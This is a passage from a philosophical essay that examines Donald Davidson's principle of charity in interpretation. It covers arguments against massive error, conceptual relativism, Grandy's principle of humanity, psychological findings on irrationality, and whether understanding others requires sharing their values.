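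The first premise is the most controversial. On an older picture, which philosophers associate with Descartes, beliefs are inner states that a person has whether or not anybody could discover them. Davidson instead held a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, looked through Davidson's writings for a defence of this starting point and found very little. What there was relied on facts about interpretation, which are relevant only if minds have to be interpretable. Ellis concludes that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind for which Davidson didn't argue, but he doesn't conclude that Davidson was wrong.

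Still, the premise has some support. Children learn their first language from what other people say and do in front of them, so it is hard to see how the meanings of words could depend on something that never shows. This defence works less well for belief. A man might privately believe that his brother is a coward and make sure nobody ever finds out. Davidson could answer that a fully informed interpreter would know what the man would say and do in every possible situation, including those in which he had no reason to hide the belief. Davidson and the defender of the older picture disagree about whether every belief would show up in that record.

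### The omniscient interpreter

Interpreters can be wrong too. Two people who both think whales are fish will understand each other well when they talk about whales. Someone might therefore suspect that a speaker and his interpreter could agree about nearly everything and both be nearly always wrong.

Davidson replied in 1983 by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause the speaker to accept any of his sentences. This omniscient interpreter uses the same method as any other interpreter, so she finds the speaker mostly right by her own standards. Since her standards are correct, he really is mostly right.

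The omniscient interpreter has attracted many objections, several of which Pritchard reviews. One is that we need charity because we start out ignorant of other people's minds, so it is not obvious why an omniscient being would need it. A defender can reply that knowing all the causes of a person's speech is not the same as knowing what the speech means. Kirk Ludwig's objection is more damaging. If we may imagine an interpreter who knows everything, we may also imagine an "omnignorant" one who is mostly wrong about the world. She can understand us only if we largely agree with her, so by the same reasoning most of our beliefs must be false. To rule her out, Davidson would have to show that nobody can be mostly wrong, and then he wouldn't need the omniscient interpreter.

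Davidson came to much the same opinion. In 1999 he said he regretted introducing the omniscient interpreter, and that if the case could be made with her, it could be made better without her. The five numbered steps don't mention her. They depend on what actually causes a person's beliefs, regardless of what an interpreter thinks causes them.

### What we must assume and what is so

The third step still faces an objection that Pritchard finds in the work of Barry Stroud and A. C. Genova. Even if interpreters have to treat people as mostly right, and each of us has to think of ourselves that way, it doesn't follow that anyone is mostly right. A historian whose only source for a siege is a box of letters may have to assume that the writers were honest, but they may still have lied.

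Davidson would say that belief is different. The letter writers were honest or dishonest long before the historian opened the box, but in the simplest cases beliefs have no subject matter until something regularly causes them. They are then about whatever causes them, and without such a cause they are not about anything and so can't be mistaken. (He later added that it takes two creatures reacting to each other and to the same object to settle which of a belief's many causes counts, which he called triangulation.) This is a good reply if causes do fix what beliefs are about. But Davidson's main reason for thinking they do is that an interpreter has to proceed as if they did. That supports the third step only if there is nothing more to a belief than an interpreter could find, so the objection leads back to the first premise.

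Stroud also worried that the argument proves too much, because if our beliefs could not be mostly false, their truth might seem to depend on our having them. But on Davidson's account, rain affects what people's beliefs are about, and whether it is raining depends only on the weather.

The brain in a vat is a better test. Suppose that the brain has always been there, and that a certain state of the computer regularly causes it to think "There is a tree." On Davidson's account, the thought is about that state of the computer, or something close to it, and is usually true. Michael Williams, whom Pritchard quotes, objects that the brain itself would presumably not understand its thoughts that way. If so, the brain avoids error only because its beliefs are about something other than what it takes them to be about, which does little to reassure anyone who worries about being a brain in a vat.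 The argument is even less reassuring for a woman whose brain was put in the vat last night. She learned the word "tree" from real trees, so her thoughts are presumably still about trees, and nearly everything she now believes about her surroundings is false.

*Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification* describes another doubt that the argument leaves open. If beliefs are by nature mostly true, a sceptic can ask whether we have any beliefs at all. Davidson's best answer is that someone who wonders about this is already thinking, and that she must know what a belief is to wonder whether one is true. Once she knows that, he says, she is really asking how to tell whether her beliefs, "which are by their nature generally true", are generally true.

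In comments from 1987, Davidson largely accepted Richard Rorty's suggestion that he was telling the sceptic to get lost more than answering him. He later wrote that if his account of thought was correct, our view of the world was basically sound and there was no point in also trying to refute scepticism. Pritchard thinks this may be the only way to deal with the problem, but he notes that it gives a sceptic who does not accept Davidson's account of belief no reason to change his mind.

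### Saturnian and Plutonian

A mind might be mostly right and still be impossible for us to understand. Conceptual relativism is the view that truth and reality depend on a conceptual scheme, the system of categories through which a person or culture organises experience, and that different people may have different schemes. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the metaphysics built into English and into Hopi, a language of Arizona, were too different to be "calibrated". Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds".

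Davidson attacked this view in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, which he delivered as a presidential address to American philosophers in Atlanta in December 1973. Davidson points out that Whorf explained in English what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn was brilliant at describing superseded science in modern terms. If people see the world from different points of view, we can compare them only by placing them on a common map, and a common map is what the relativist says we don't have. He then argues roughly as follows:

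1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody could translate some or all of what one of them says into the other's language.
2. We can make sense of a wholly untranslatable language only if we have some test, other than translation, for whether something is a language.
3. There is no such test.
4. If translation fails only in part, nothing can settle whether the speakers have different concepts or just different beliefs.
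5. So we can make no clear sense of the claim that people have different conceptual schemes.

Under the first premise, a scheme is a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so English and German speakers can share one. Davidson thought that separating schemes from languages would only double the problem, because we would have to imagine a mind with one set of categories using a language with another.

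He believed that nothing counts as speech unless we can translate it, which would support the next two premises, but he thought this claim needed an argument. One reason to accept it is that speaking requires very specific beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright has to present himself as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how we could credit him with such a belief if we could not translate anything he said.

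Davidson doubts that a chain of translations shows there could be languages we can't translate. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. With enough small differences along the chain, the last language could be as alien as we like. But Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

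This answer seems too quick. Suppose we have talked with Saturnians for years and everything they have told us has turned out to be true. Some of them come back from Pluto able to build machines they couldn't build before, and they say the Plutonians explained how. We would have good evidence that Plutonian was a language. A better reply would be that if the Saturnians can put the explanation into Saturnian, and we can translate Saturnian, they can pass it on to us. Plutonian could be beyond our understanding only if each translation loses a little and the losses add up. In that case translation is a matter of degree, and there may be no point in the chain where it fails completely.

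### Organising a closet, fitting the facts

Relativists have offered other tests. They say that a language organises or fits either the world or experience. Davidson argues that only things with parts can be organised. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to leave them alone and organise the closet itself. The same is true of experience. If it consists of events like losing a button or hearing an oboe, a language that organises it distinguishes the things that ours does, and we should be able to translate much of that language.

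A language could fit experience only through its sentences, which predict what will happen or agree with the evidence. Davidson thinks that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and saying that the sentence also fits the facts adds nothing. So an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he doubts that we understand what that means.

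His reason is Convention T, Tarski's requirement that the T-sentences of a theory of truth contain translations. Davidson calls this our best account of how we use the concept of truth. If he is right, we cannot separate the idea of truth in a language from the idea of translating that language.

Many readers suspect that Davidson has confused what we can recognise with what can exist. Convention T sets out what an English speaker needs to state a theory of truth for a language. If she can't state one, that language's speakers may still be saying true things. Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, imagines a follower of Aristotle who travels by time machine to a modern physics laboratory and tries to match what the physicists say with things he could already say. He would surely not get far, but the physicists would still be speaking a language.

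Baldino accepts the principle of charity, agreeing that nobody can interpret people while finding them wrong about nearly everything. But he says that in the cases Kuhn described, scientists on opposite sides fail to interpret one another at all, which is different from interpreting one another uncharitably. In his view, Davidson has shown that we can't succeed without charity, but not that we always have the concepts we need to be charitable. The Aristotelian could still learn modern physics from scratch, as a student does, without translating it. Baldino calls this "going native".

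The best reply on Davidson's behalf is that he was claiming only that a fully informed interpreter could discover all the facts about what someone believes and means, not that things in general exist only if we can detect them. This claim is also the first premise of the argument against massive error. But even if we grant it, the fully informed interpreter need not be one of us. Saturnians might be best placed to interpret Plutonians.

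Davidson could add that the Aristotelian, once he has learned physics, can teach his old friends the new words, so Greek could eventually contain a translation of everything the physicists say, much as English now has words for superseded theories. This seems right, but Davidson would then have shown only that we could extend our language to cover any language we are able to learn, not that we are able to learn every language.

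### Concepts or beliefs?

When translation fails only in part, the relativist can use the shared part to describe the rest. Davidson agreed that we can describe local differences this way, and he did not object to the idea that relativity theory changed the concept of simultaneity. But, as with the friend who called a ketch a "yawl", he saw no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

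Davidson imagines being the Minister of Scientific Language, who orders people to talk about physiological states instead of feelings and intentions. One citizen now says that his nerves are in a certain condition when he would once have said that he was sad. The minister can't tell from the new words whether the man has new concepts or is saying what he said before in physiological terms. Davidson suggests that Kuhn's scientists, too, may differ only in words that a dictionary could explain.

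But two things can have clear cases even if no clear line separates them. The minister could learn a lot by asking whether the man would stop saying his nerves were in that condition if a brain scan showed otherwise. So the fourth premise is too strong if it means we can never have reason to say that people's concepts differ. It is more plausible as a warning that such differences are matters of degree, and that we can describe them only if we have a great deal in common.

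Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only one idea of a conceptual scheme, which he took from Quine. In this view, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and people who change schemes come to accept many sentences they used to reject. Wang thinks a scheme is instead the set of categories and presuppositions that make such sentences possible. He says nobody seriously believes that all Chinese speakers share a scheme that English speakers lack.

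Wang's main example is a traditional Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. In Chinese medicine, illness comes from a loss of balance between yin and yang. Wang says that a Western doctor would not understand what the statement asserted, so the question of whether it was true or false would not arise for her. If many of the physician's central statements are like this, she cannot use charity to interpret them.

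This is a real gap in Davidson's account, since he says little about sentences that an interpreter thinks are neither true nor false. However, Wang explains the physician's theory in English well enough for a reader to see why the Western doctor is puzzled. The two doctors also agree about a great deal, including that the patient has a spleen and that it hurts. Wang proposes that schemes organise the world of everyday experience, with its trees, rivers and other people, and not raw material that nobody has yet put into concepts. People whose schemes differed only in this way would still share that world. Wang may have rescued a modest relativism from Davidson's attack, but his example doesn't support the idea of a wholly alien mind.

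### Why not one scheme for everyone?

Davidson argued that if we can't make sense of people having different conceptual schemes, we can't make sense of their all having the same one either, so he refused to conclude that they do. He had already remarked that "even monotheists have religion", meaning that people who believe in a single scheme are still under the influence of the idea of a scheme.

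Goldberg uses the remark against Davidson. Davidson defined a scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another, and he argued that all languages belong to a single such set, so by his own definition there is one scheme. Goldberg compares charity with the principles that Kant thought every human mind brings to experience, such as that events have causes. Kant held that we could know nothing about the world without these principles, just as Davidson held that we could know nothing about what others mean or believe without charity. Davidson once suggested that charity had the special status Kant gave to such principles.

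Davidson later answered that it was better not to speak of one scheme, because that suggests we know what having several would be like. Goldberg replies that we don't need a second scheme for contrast, because we can contrast languages with noises that aren't language. The reply seems fair, and if a scheme is only a set of languages, there is no harm in saying we all share one.

But Goldberg also concludes that what we think and say never describes the world as it is independently of our scheme. That doesn't follow from the principle of charity. Kant's principles are supposed to shape raw sensations into a world of objects, whereas an interpreter uses charity to match a speaker's words with things that are already there, such as rabbits and rain. Goldberg argues that Davidson still needs something like Kant's raw material because Davidson accepted that there are causal steps between objects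 and beliefs. But those steps are things like light and nerve signals, which we describe and study as we do rabbits.

Davidson did accept that truth is relative to a language, which he considered familiar and harmless. In Goldberg's example, "China has over one billion people" is true in American English but false in traditional British English, where a billion is a million million. Speakers of both can still agree on how many people China has.

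## Must others be counted right, or only understandable?

Davidson's argument against massive error depends on the part of charity that concerns truth. Some philosophers agree that interpreters need a principle of charity, but think it should require only that speakers make sense, which they can do even when they are wrong.

### Drips from an air conditioner

Suppose a visitor from a cool country arrives in a hot city on a clear night. Water drips on his head as he walks beneath a row of air conditioners, and he says, "It's raining." Jackman discusses this kind of mistake as an apparent counterexample to charity. If an interpreter had to make as many of the visitor's sentences true as possible, she could decide that his word "raining" also covers drips from air conditioners. His remark would then be true, but hardly anyone would interpret him that way.

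In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity instead. An interpreter who follows it attributes to a speaker the beliefs and desires she would have in his circumstances, whether or not the beliefs are true. She too would have thought it was raining if water had fallen on her in the dark, so she takes the visitor to believe, wrongly, that it is raining. Grandy's reason was that we mostly predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their position. If we know that the visitor thinks it is raining, we can expect him to put up his umbrella and to be surprised when the next street is dry.

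The principle of humanity also stops us from crediting people with truths they had no way of knowing. Suppose we could translate a medieval farmer's remark either as "Sickness comes from bad air" or as "Sickness comes from germs in the air". A crude principle of charity favours the second translation because it is closer to the truth. But the farmer had no reason to believe in germs, and in his place we wouldn't have believed in them either.

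Davidson's principle already comes close to Grandy's in cases like these. He wanted interpreters to optimise agreement while allowing for explicable error, and the visitor's error is easy to explain. We usually find an error explicable when we can see how we might have made it ourselves, which is nearly Grandy's test.

The two principles give different results when someone's circumstances mislead him about almost everything. Ludwig describes the traditional view that a person could reason perfectly while an evil demon deceived him about his surroundings. Grandy's interpreter can accept this, because she would believe the same things if she had the same experiences. She can therefore attribute to the victim beliefs that are reasonable but nearly all false. Davidson can't accept that someone could be deceived like this for his whole life, because he thinks our simplest beliefs are about whatever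 regularly causes them. Anyone who replaces charity with humanity therefore loses Davidson's argument that most of our plain beliefs must be true.

The principle of humanity also has a difficulty, because it is hard to say what belongs to a speaker's circumstances. If they include only the street and the water, an interpreter who knows about air conditioners might look up and not be fooled. But she would believe whatever the visitor believes if they include everything about him, even his habits of reasoning, and then the principle rules nothing out. So she has to imagine having his evidence and his ignorance while still reasoning in her own way. That works for the visitor, who reasons well, but gives her less guidance about people who reason badly.

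### Celia and Elsie

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thought that interpretation should maximise knowledge. In *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004), he rejected Davidson's principle because he took it to maximise truth instead. In *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (2012), McGlynn sets out Williamson's main example and argues against his conclusion.

Emanuel wrongly believes that he can tell people's life stories from their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and makes twenty judgments such as "She grew up by the sea" and "She has two brothers". All twenty are false of Celia but happen to be true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of. He also judges "She is standing in front of me", which is true of Celia but not of Elsie.

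If "she" refers to Elsie, twenty of Emanuel's twenty-one judgments are true. If it refers to Celia, only one is. By crude charity, "she" would therefore refer to Elsie, though he is obviously thinking about Celia. Williamson gets the right answer by counting knowledge. Emanuel knows nothing about Elsie on either interpretation, because his guesses would fit her only by luck. But he can see that Celia is in front of him, so he knows one thing about her.

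Williamson agrees that Emanuel's looking at Celia helps explain why he is thinking about her, but he wants to know why some causal connections let us think about a thing and others don't. He also wants an account that covers things like numbers, which don't cause anything. He suggests that a causal connection lets us think about an object roughly when it lets us gain knowledge of that object. If interpretation maximises knowledge, then beliefs tend by their nature to be knowledge, which would give Williamson a reply to some kinds of scepticism.

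McGlynn replies with a case in which Jane is taking part in a trial of a drug that causes hallucinations. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane keeps her eyes on Helen and judges "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes", which are both true. McGlynn argues that Jane doesn't know either, because she knows that she is likely to hallucinate and could easily have been looking at one of the imaginary people. Yet her judgments are about Helen, and her visual connection to Helen seems to be enough to make them so, even without knowledge.

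Williamson could say that the connection *would* have given Jane knowledge in more normal conditions. McGlynn has no counterexample to this weaker claim, but he points out that it no longer implies our beliefs are mostly knowledge, or even mostly true.

Davidson probably wouldn't have chosen Elsie either. His interpreter looks for what prompts people to accept sentences, and would notice that Emanuel usually says "she" of a woman he is looking at or has just mentioned. The example counts against the crude principle, which Davidson had good reasons to reject anyway.

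Maximising knowledge also doesn't settle the case of the visitor and the air conditioners, at least if we consider his remark by itself. If he used "raining" for drips as well as rain, he would know that it was "raining". To see that this reading is wrong, an interpreter needs to consider what else he says, such as that rain falls from clouds and wets the whole street.

### How many beliefs does anyone have?

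We can count Emanuel's judgments only because the example gives us a fixed number of them. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, reports a 1988 objection by Fuller. Davidson talked of maximising agreement and said that error needs a large background of truth. Fuller thought such talk was incoherent because nobody can count truths or agreements.

In Jackman's example, someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. False beliefs multiply in the same way. The visitor who wrongly thinks it is raining is also committed to the claim that it is raining and three is odd, that it is raining and five is odd, and so on. If all these commitments count, everyone is right about infinitely many things and wrong about infinitely many others.

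Davidson answered in 1999 that he had spoken loosely about quantity, and that particular cases give such talk content. According to Dresner, Davidson thought interpreters can and must choose charitable readings without counting beliefs. This is true of many choices, since an interpreter doesn't need a total to see that one reading of "Gavagai" would make a speaker repeatedly wrong about rabbits. Jackman proposes another way to compare readings, which is to give more weight to the beliefs a speaker would abandon last. Once the visitor saw the air conditioners, he would give up "It's raining" before he gave up "Rain falls from clouds".

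Davidson's answer works less well for his claim that most of anyone's beliefs are true, because that claim isn't a comparison between two readings. That is another reason to prefer his more careful claim about our plainest beliefs.

### Four cards and a bank teller

Charity also requires interpreters to find speakers coherent, but psychologists have designed simple tests of reasoning that most people fail. The British psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the best known, the selection task, in the 1960s. In the version Ludwig describes, four cards show E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other.

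The right answer is E and 4, because only a card with a vowel and an even number would break the rule. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four early experiments with 128 participants. Forty-six per cent chose the equivalent of E and 5, 33 per cent chose only the equivalent of E, and 4 per cent chose the right pair.

People have done similarly poorly in later experiments with letters and numbers, but they do much better with some familiar rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 American students to imagine that they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. Each card showed a person's drink on one side and age on the other. Twenty-nine correctly chose the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of the 40 solved a version with letters and numbers.

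In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

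A charitable interpreter might suppose that the students took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman considered this reading and changed the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. In another group, 57 per cent still thought it less probable than the second.

Other researchers have found the effect, but its size depends a lot on how they ask the question. Klaus Fiedler reported in 1988 that the error rate fell from 91 to 22 per cent when he asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. When Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the original question in 2010, 58 per cent of participants got it wrong with no money at stake, and 33 per cent got it wrong when they could earn money for a correct answer.

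### Should charity give way?

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett thought that charity should yield to findings like these. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five principles, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give that interpretation any special preference in advance.
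3. Don't judge people irrational unless you have an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing when they break the rules of good reasoning.
4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They defend the third. One of their examples compares two hospitals that average 15 and 45 births a day. People tend to think that both will have equally many days with an unusual proportion of boys. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days with 15 births, and on about 7 per cent of days with 45. Thagard and Nisbett attribute such errors to simple shortcuts that work for many problems but fail for others. Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda problem in the same way. The students judged probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than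 she resembles a typical bank teller.

If psychologists followed the fourth or fifth principle, they would keep looking for an interpretation on which the students were right. They might never discover the shortcut, and they would have no reason to teach people how to avoid it.

Thagard and Nisbett also disagree with Quine about contradictions. Suppose our translations of a speaker's words for "and" and "not" have worked in many sentences, and then he says something that translates as a contradiction. Quine would doubt the translation. Thagard and Nisbett think we may have better reason to trust it and conclude that the speaker has contradicted himself. Their example is the German philosopher Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel was using ordinary German words for "and" and "not", and the context shows that he meant to challenge the law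 against contradictions.

Ludwig replies that experiments like Wason's don't threaten the idea that thinkers must be largely rational. A psychologist can say that someone chose the wrong cards only if she already assumes that he understood the instructions, wants to follow them, and believes that turning a card over will show what is on the back. He has to be reasonable about all this for her to call his choice a mistake. Ludwig borrows a comparison from Ernest Sosa, that human eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard, but this doesn't mean most of us can't see well.

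This seems to meet the challenge, because Davidson never claimed that people reason well on every kind of problem.

Ludwig also suggests that some apparent errors come from how people understand the task. A card sharp who says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace" implies that all the aces have the mark. If participants similarly take Wason's rule to mean also that every odd number has a vowel behind it, they have a reason to turn over the 5. But on that reading they should turn over all four cards, and most don't. Reading "if" charitably therefore explains why they turn over the 5, but not why they leave other cards unturned. Ludwig attributes the neglect of the 4 to inattention, and he says that people understand the mistake once someone explains it. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed students a correct and an incorrect argument about Linda, 65 per cent found the incorrect one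 more convincing.

Thagard and Nisbett think Davidson defends too strong a principle of charity, but their third principle is compatible with his. Henderson, in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a rule for making a first rough translation. Once researchers have that translation, they can find people irrational where the evidence supports it. Davidson would add that the translation has to stay mostly unchanged, or the researchers would no longer know what the irrational beliefs were about.

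### The city of Gullible

O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines people whose inconsistency goes much further. The citizens of Gullible believe whatever anyone tells them. They regard trust as the highest virtue and expel anyone who doubts another's word. This did little harm until tourists began lying to them for fun. The Gulliblians had found out for themselves that the world is round, and now they also believe it is flat. They argue passionately that meat is murder, then happily eat steak tartare with the tourists. Some stand about, unable to decide whether to put up Christmas decorations.

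Davidson allowed that a person could believe each of two contradictory things if something in the mind kept them apart. According to O'Brien, Davidson also required that most of the person's beliefs be consistent and that the person be able to recover from the contradiction. O'Brien thinks Gullible shows that both requirements are mistaken. Contradictions are everywhere in Gullible, and its citizens could learn to live with them by never thinking about both sides at once. We can still understand the citizens because we can imagine caring about trust as much as they do.

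An interpreter in Gullible would certainly go wrong if she assumed that nobody believes both a claim and its opposite. But she could still begin by looking for consistency. O'Brien says that the citizens are aware of at most one of two contradictory beliefs at a time, and that they don't believe anything of the form "p and not p". So at any moment, adding their word for "not" to a sentence would still turn a yes into a no, and she could use this to identify the word. The citizens also need many beliefs that nobody has contradicted. For example, those who think both that the world is round and that it is flat still consistently believe that there is a world and that it has a shape.

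The tourists could also tell the Gulliblians that trust is a vice, that nobody has ever visited the city, and that steak is a kind of hat, and the citizens would have to believe it all. As the contradictions spread to the beliefs that explain why they trust people and those that connect their words with things, it becomes harder to say what they think. O'Brien himself doubts that he could understand people who took a drug that made them draw the opposite of every conclusion they should.

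Gullible is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that most of a person's beliefs must be free of contradiction, but not to the claim that some coherent background is necessary. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs, and thought philosophers had too readily accepted idealised standards. His condition, as O'Brien quotes it, is that a believer would sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. O'Brien rejects even this, but the condition is vague enough that the Gulliblians might meet it.

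### A guess, a law or a condition

These disputes also depend on what kind of claim the principle of charity is. If it is only a probable guess, as Quine's remark about silliness suggests, then exceptions are unsurprising, and enough evidence of silliness can outweigh it. Jackman notes that Quine later gave a firmer reason for a related rule, "Save the obvious", under which translators should translate sentences that are obvious to the speakers as true and preferably obvious ones. His reason was that translators had to rely on some kind of evidence and had nothing better to use.

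Davidson holds that charity is a condition on having thoughts, and that we can know this without doing experiments. Ludwig reconstructs Davidson's argument for the half of charity that concerns truth by comparing it with Hume's problem about prediction. We can reasonably infer the future from the past only if nature is uniform, but Hume argued that we can't establish this uniformity without already relying on such inferences. Similarly, a radical interpreter can learn what speakers mean only if their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. To show that these beliefs are mostly true, Davidson needs an independent guarantee that interpretation can succeed.

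He finds it in the idea that language is by nature a means of communication. Ludwig replies that this guarantees less than Davidson needs. It may be enough that we could interpret a speaker if our own beliefs were mostly true and the speaker believed similar things. Davidson needs any possible speaker to be able to interpret every other, in any circumstances, from public evidence alone. Ludwig adds that we can usually understand people without such a guarantee, because their bodies and surroundings are like ours, which tells us a good deal about what they are likely to think.

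Peter Pagin offered a third view in 2006. As Dresner reports it, Pagin asks how anyone could justify charity as a foundation for interpretation. We would have to appeal to our judgments about what people mean, but these are the judgments that charity is supposed to justify. Pagin proposes that charity is an empirical generalisation from everyday facts about meaning. Like the laws of physics, it could still be necessary even though we discover it by investigation.

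Pagin's view avoids the circularity, but it makes charity less useful against scepticism. We could discover such a law only by comparing what people believe with how things are, and a sceptic doubts that we know how things are.

Davidson has a better case that others' beliefs must be coherent than that they must be true. As Ludwig points out, the less coherence we find in a creature's supposed beliefs and desires, the less clear it is that the creature has any. But when we imagine the demon's victim, whose beliefs are false but fit together, we seem to understand him perfectly well. To conclude that we don't, we would first have to accept Davidson's account of what beliefs are about.

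## Does understanding others require sharing their values?

An interpreter has to work out what speakers want as well as what they believe, and Davidson thought charity applied to wants too. His 1970 remark about "lovers of the good" hinted at this, and he explained it much more fully in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995). He used "evaluation" to mean any attitude of wanting or cherishing something, or of thinking it right or obligatory. People often express evaluations without using words like "good". For example, a friend who shares your taste in cars can tell that you like one when you mention its gear ratios.

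### Two mountains

Davidson imagines wanting to see into the next valley and having two mountains to choose from. K1 is easier to climb but may not have the view, while K2 is harder but certain to have it. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and not see it, and climbing K2 falls in between.

Suppose a stranger climbs K2 instead of K1, and an interpreter assumes that K1 with a view is worth 100 to her, K1 without a view 0, and K2 50. On that assumption, she must think K1 has no better than an even chance of a view, or she would have climbed it. But she may also enjoy hard climbs. If K2 is worth 90 to her, she would choose it even if she were 80 per cent sure of a view from K1. Her choice therefore shows that she has doubts about K1 only if the interpreter is right about her desires.

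The interpreter could keep inventing desires. Perhaps the stranger wants to wear out her left boot and has no interest in valleys. Davidson answers that the interpreter must start by assuming that the stranger mostly wants what the interpreter would find worth wanting in the same position. He thought that our desires, like our beliefs, are caused by their objects. So an interpreter can identify what other people want only by assuming that the same things cause similar desires in them as in herself.

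Davidson thought people's values had to match in some cases, but only "in enough to give point to our differences". In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986), he allowed that a person's desires may be able to differ from the interpreter's more than their beliefs can. He also thought it was usually harder to make sense of a disagreement about general principles than one about a particular act.

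Charity in interpreting desires, as in interpreting beliefs, has nothing to do with being nice. An interpreter who concludes that a man flatters his boss because he wants a promotion has attributed an understandable desire to him without praising him.

### From shared wants to objective values

From this, Davidson drew the much bolder conclusion that value judgments, like scientific claims, are objective, meaning that their truth does not depend on who makes them or on that person's society. Scheffler remarked in a 1990 review of Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* that many people find it obvious that science is objective in a way that ethics is not, even if they can't say exactly what the difference is.

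What is right can still depend on the circumstances. As Plato pointed out, it may be right to hand a weapon to a man whom thieves are attacking but wrong to hand it to a deranged man who wants to kill himself. Davidson also refused to discuss where in the world values are. He said that weights and colours have no location either, but some things really are heavy or green.

His main argument goes roughly like this:

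1. An interpreter can work out what people value only by assuming that the same things mostly lead them and her to similar evaluations.
2. So people who understand each other share many of their basic values.
3. Two people really disagree about whether an act is wrong only if they have the same act in mind and share criteria for calling acts wrong.
4. These shared criteria determine which of them is right.
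5. So judgments about right and wrong are true or false, whoever makes them.

Davidson expected people's "enlightened" values to converge. Enlightened values are the reasons people would have for valuing things and acting if they had all the non-evaluative facts straight. If two people seemed to differ in these values, and neither ignorance nor confusion explained it, he took this as a sign that one had misinterpreted the other. He thought agreement matters because without it there would be no common standard by which anyone could be right or wrong, but he did not claim that agreement makes a value correct.

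Davidson also had a shorter argument that value judgments can be true or false. Someone may say, "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will." A sentence with "and" is true if and only if both parts are true. If "I ought to visit my sick friend" could not be true, it is hard to see what "and" would mean here. Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that people's values agree, because a cruel man's judgments about what he ought to do could all be false.

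### Can anthropologists understand a morality they reject?

Hurley applied Davidson's argument to whole ethical outlooks. Hurley held that understanding an ethical outlook involves finding it largely true, and that it therefore makes no sense to say, as anthropologists often do, that one understands a people's ethics and thinks it largely false. If an interpreter thought that most of what a people said about "courage" was false, a follower of Davidson would ask why she thought they were talking about courage.

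Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, quotes Hurley as saying that an interpreter has to assume only the values that make a problem intelligible, and that these don't settle how to solve it when fundamental values conflict. Suppose one people expects a mother to hide a son who has killed someone, and another expects her to hand him over. Both may think loyalty and justice matter, and differ only about which matters more here. An interpreter who agrees that loyalty and justice matter can understand either people and still disagree with it about what the mother should do. On Hurley's view, though, an interpreter couldn't understand people who appealed mostly to considerations she thought didn't matter at all.

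Gopal Sreenivasan defended the anthropologists by looking at thick descriptions, terms that both describe and evaluate. "Courageous", for example, describes someone as facing danger in a certain way and also praises her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept", said that such concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They usually give people reasons to act, and whether they apply depends on how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many of them belong to particular cultures. "Chaste" is used in a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" in a culture of honour. A thick description is alien to an interpreter if she has no word for it and doesn't share the outlook that gives people a reason to use it.

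Sreenivasan imagined a language with a significant number of alien thick descriptions. Suppose islanders call a man "torvan" when he has answered an insult to his family with violence, and mean it as praise. They accept "Oru is torvan". The interpreter knows that Oru broke a man's arm over an insult to his sister, but she sees nothing admirable in this.

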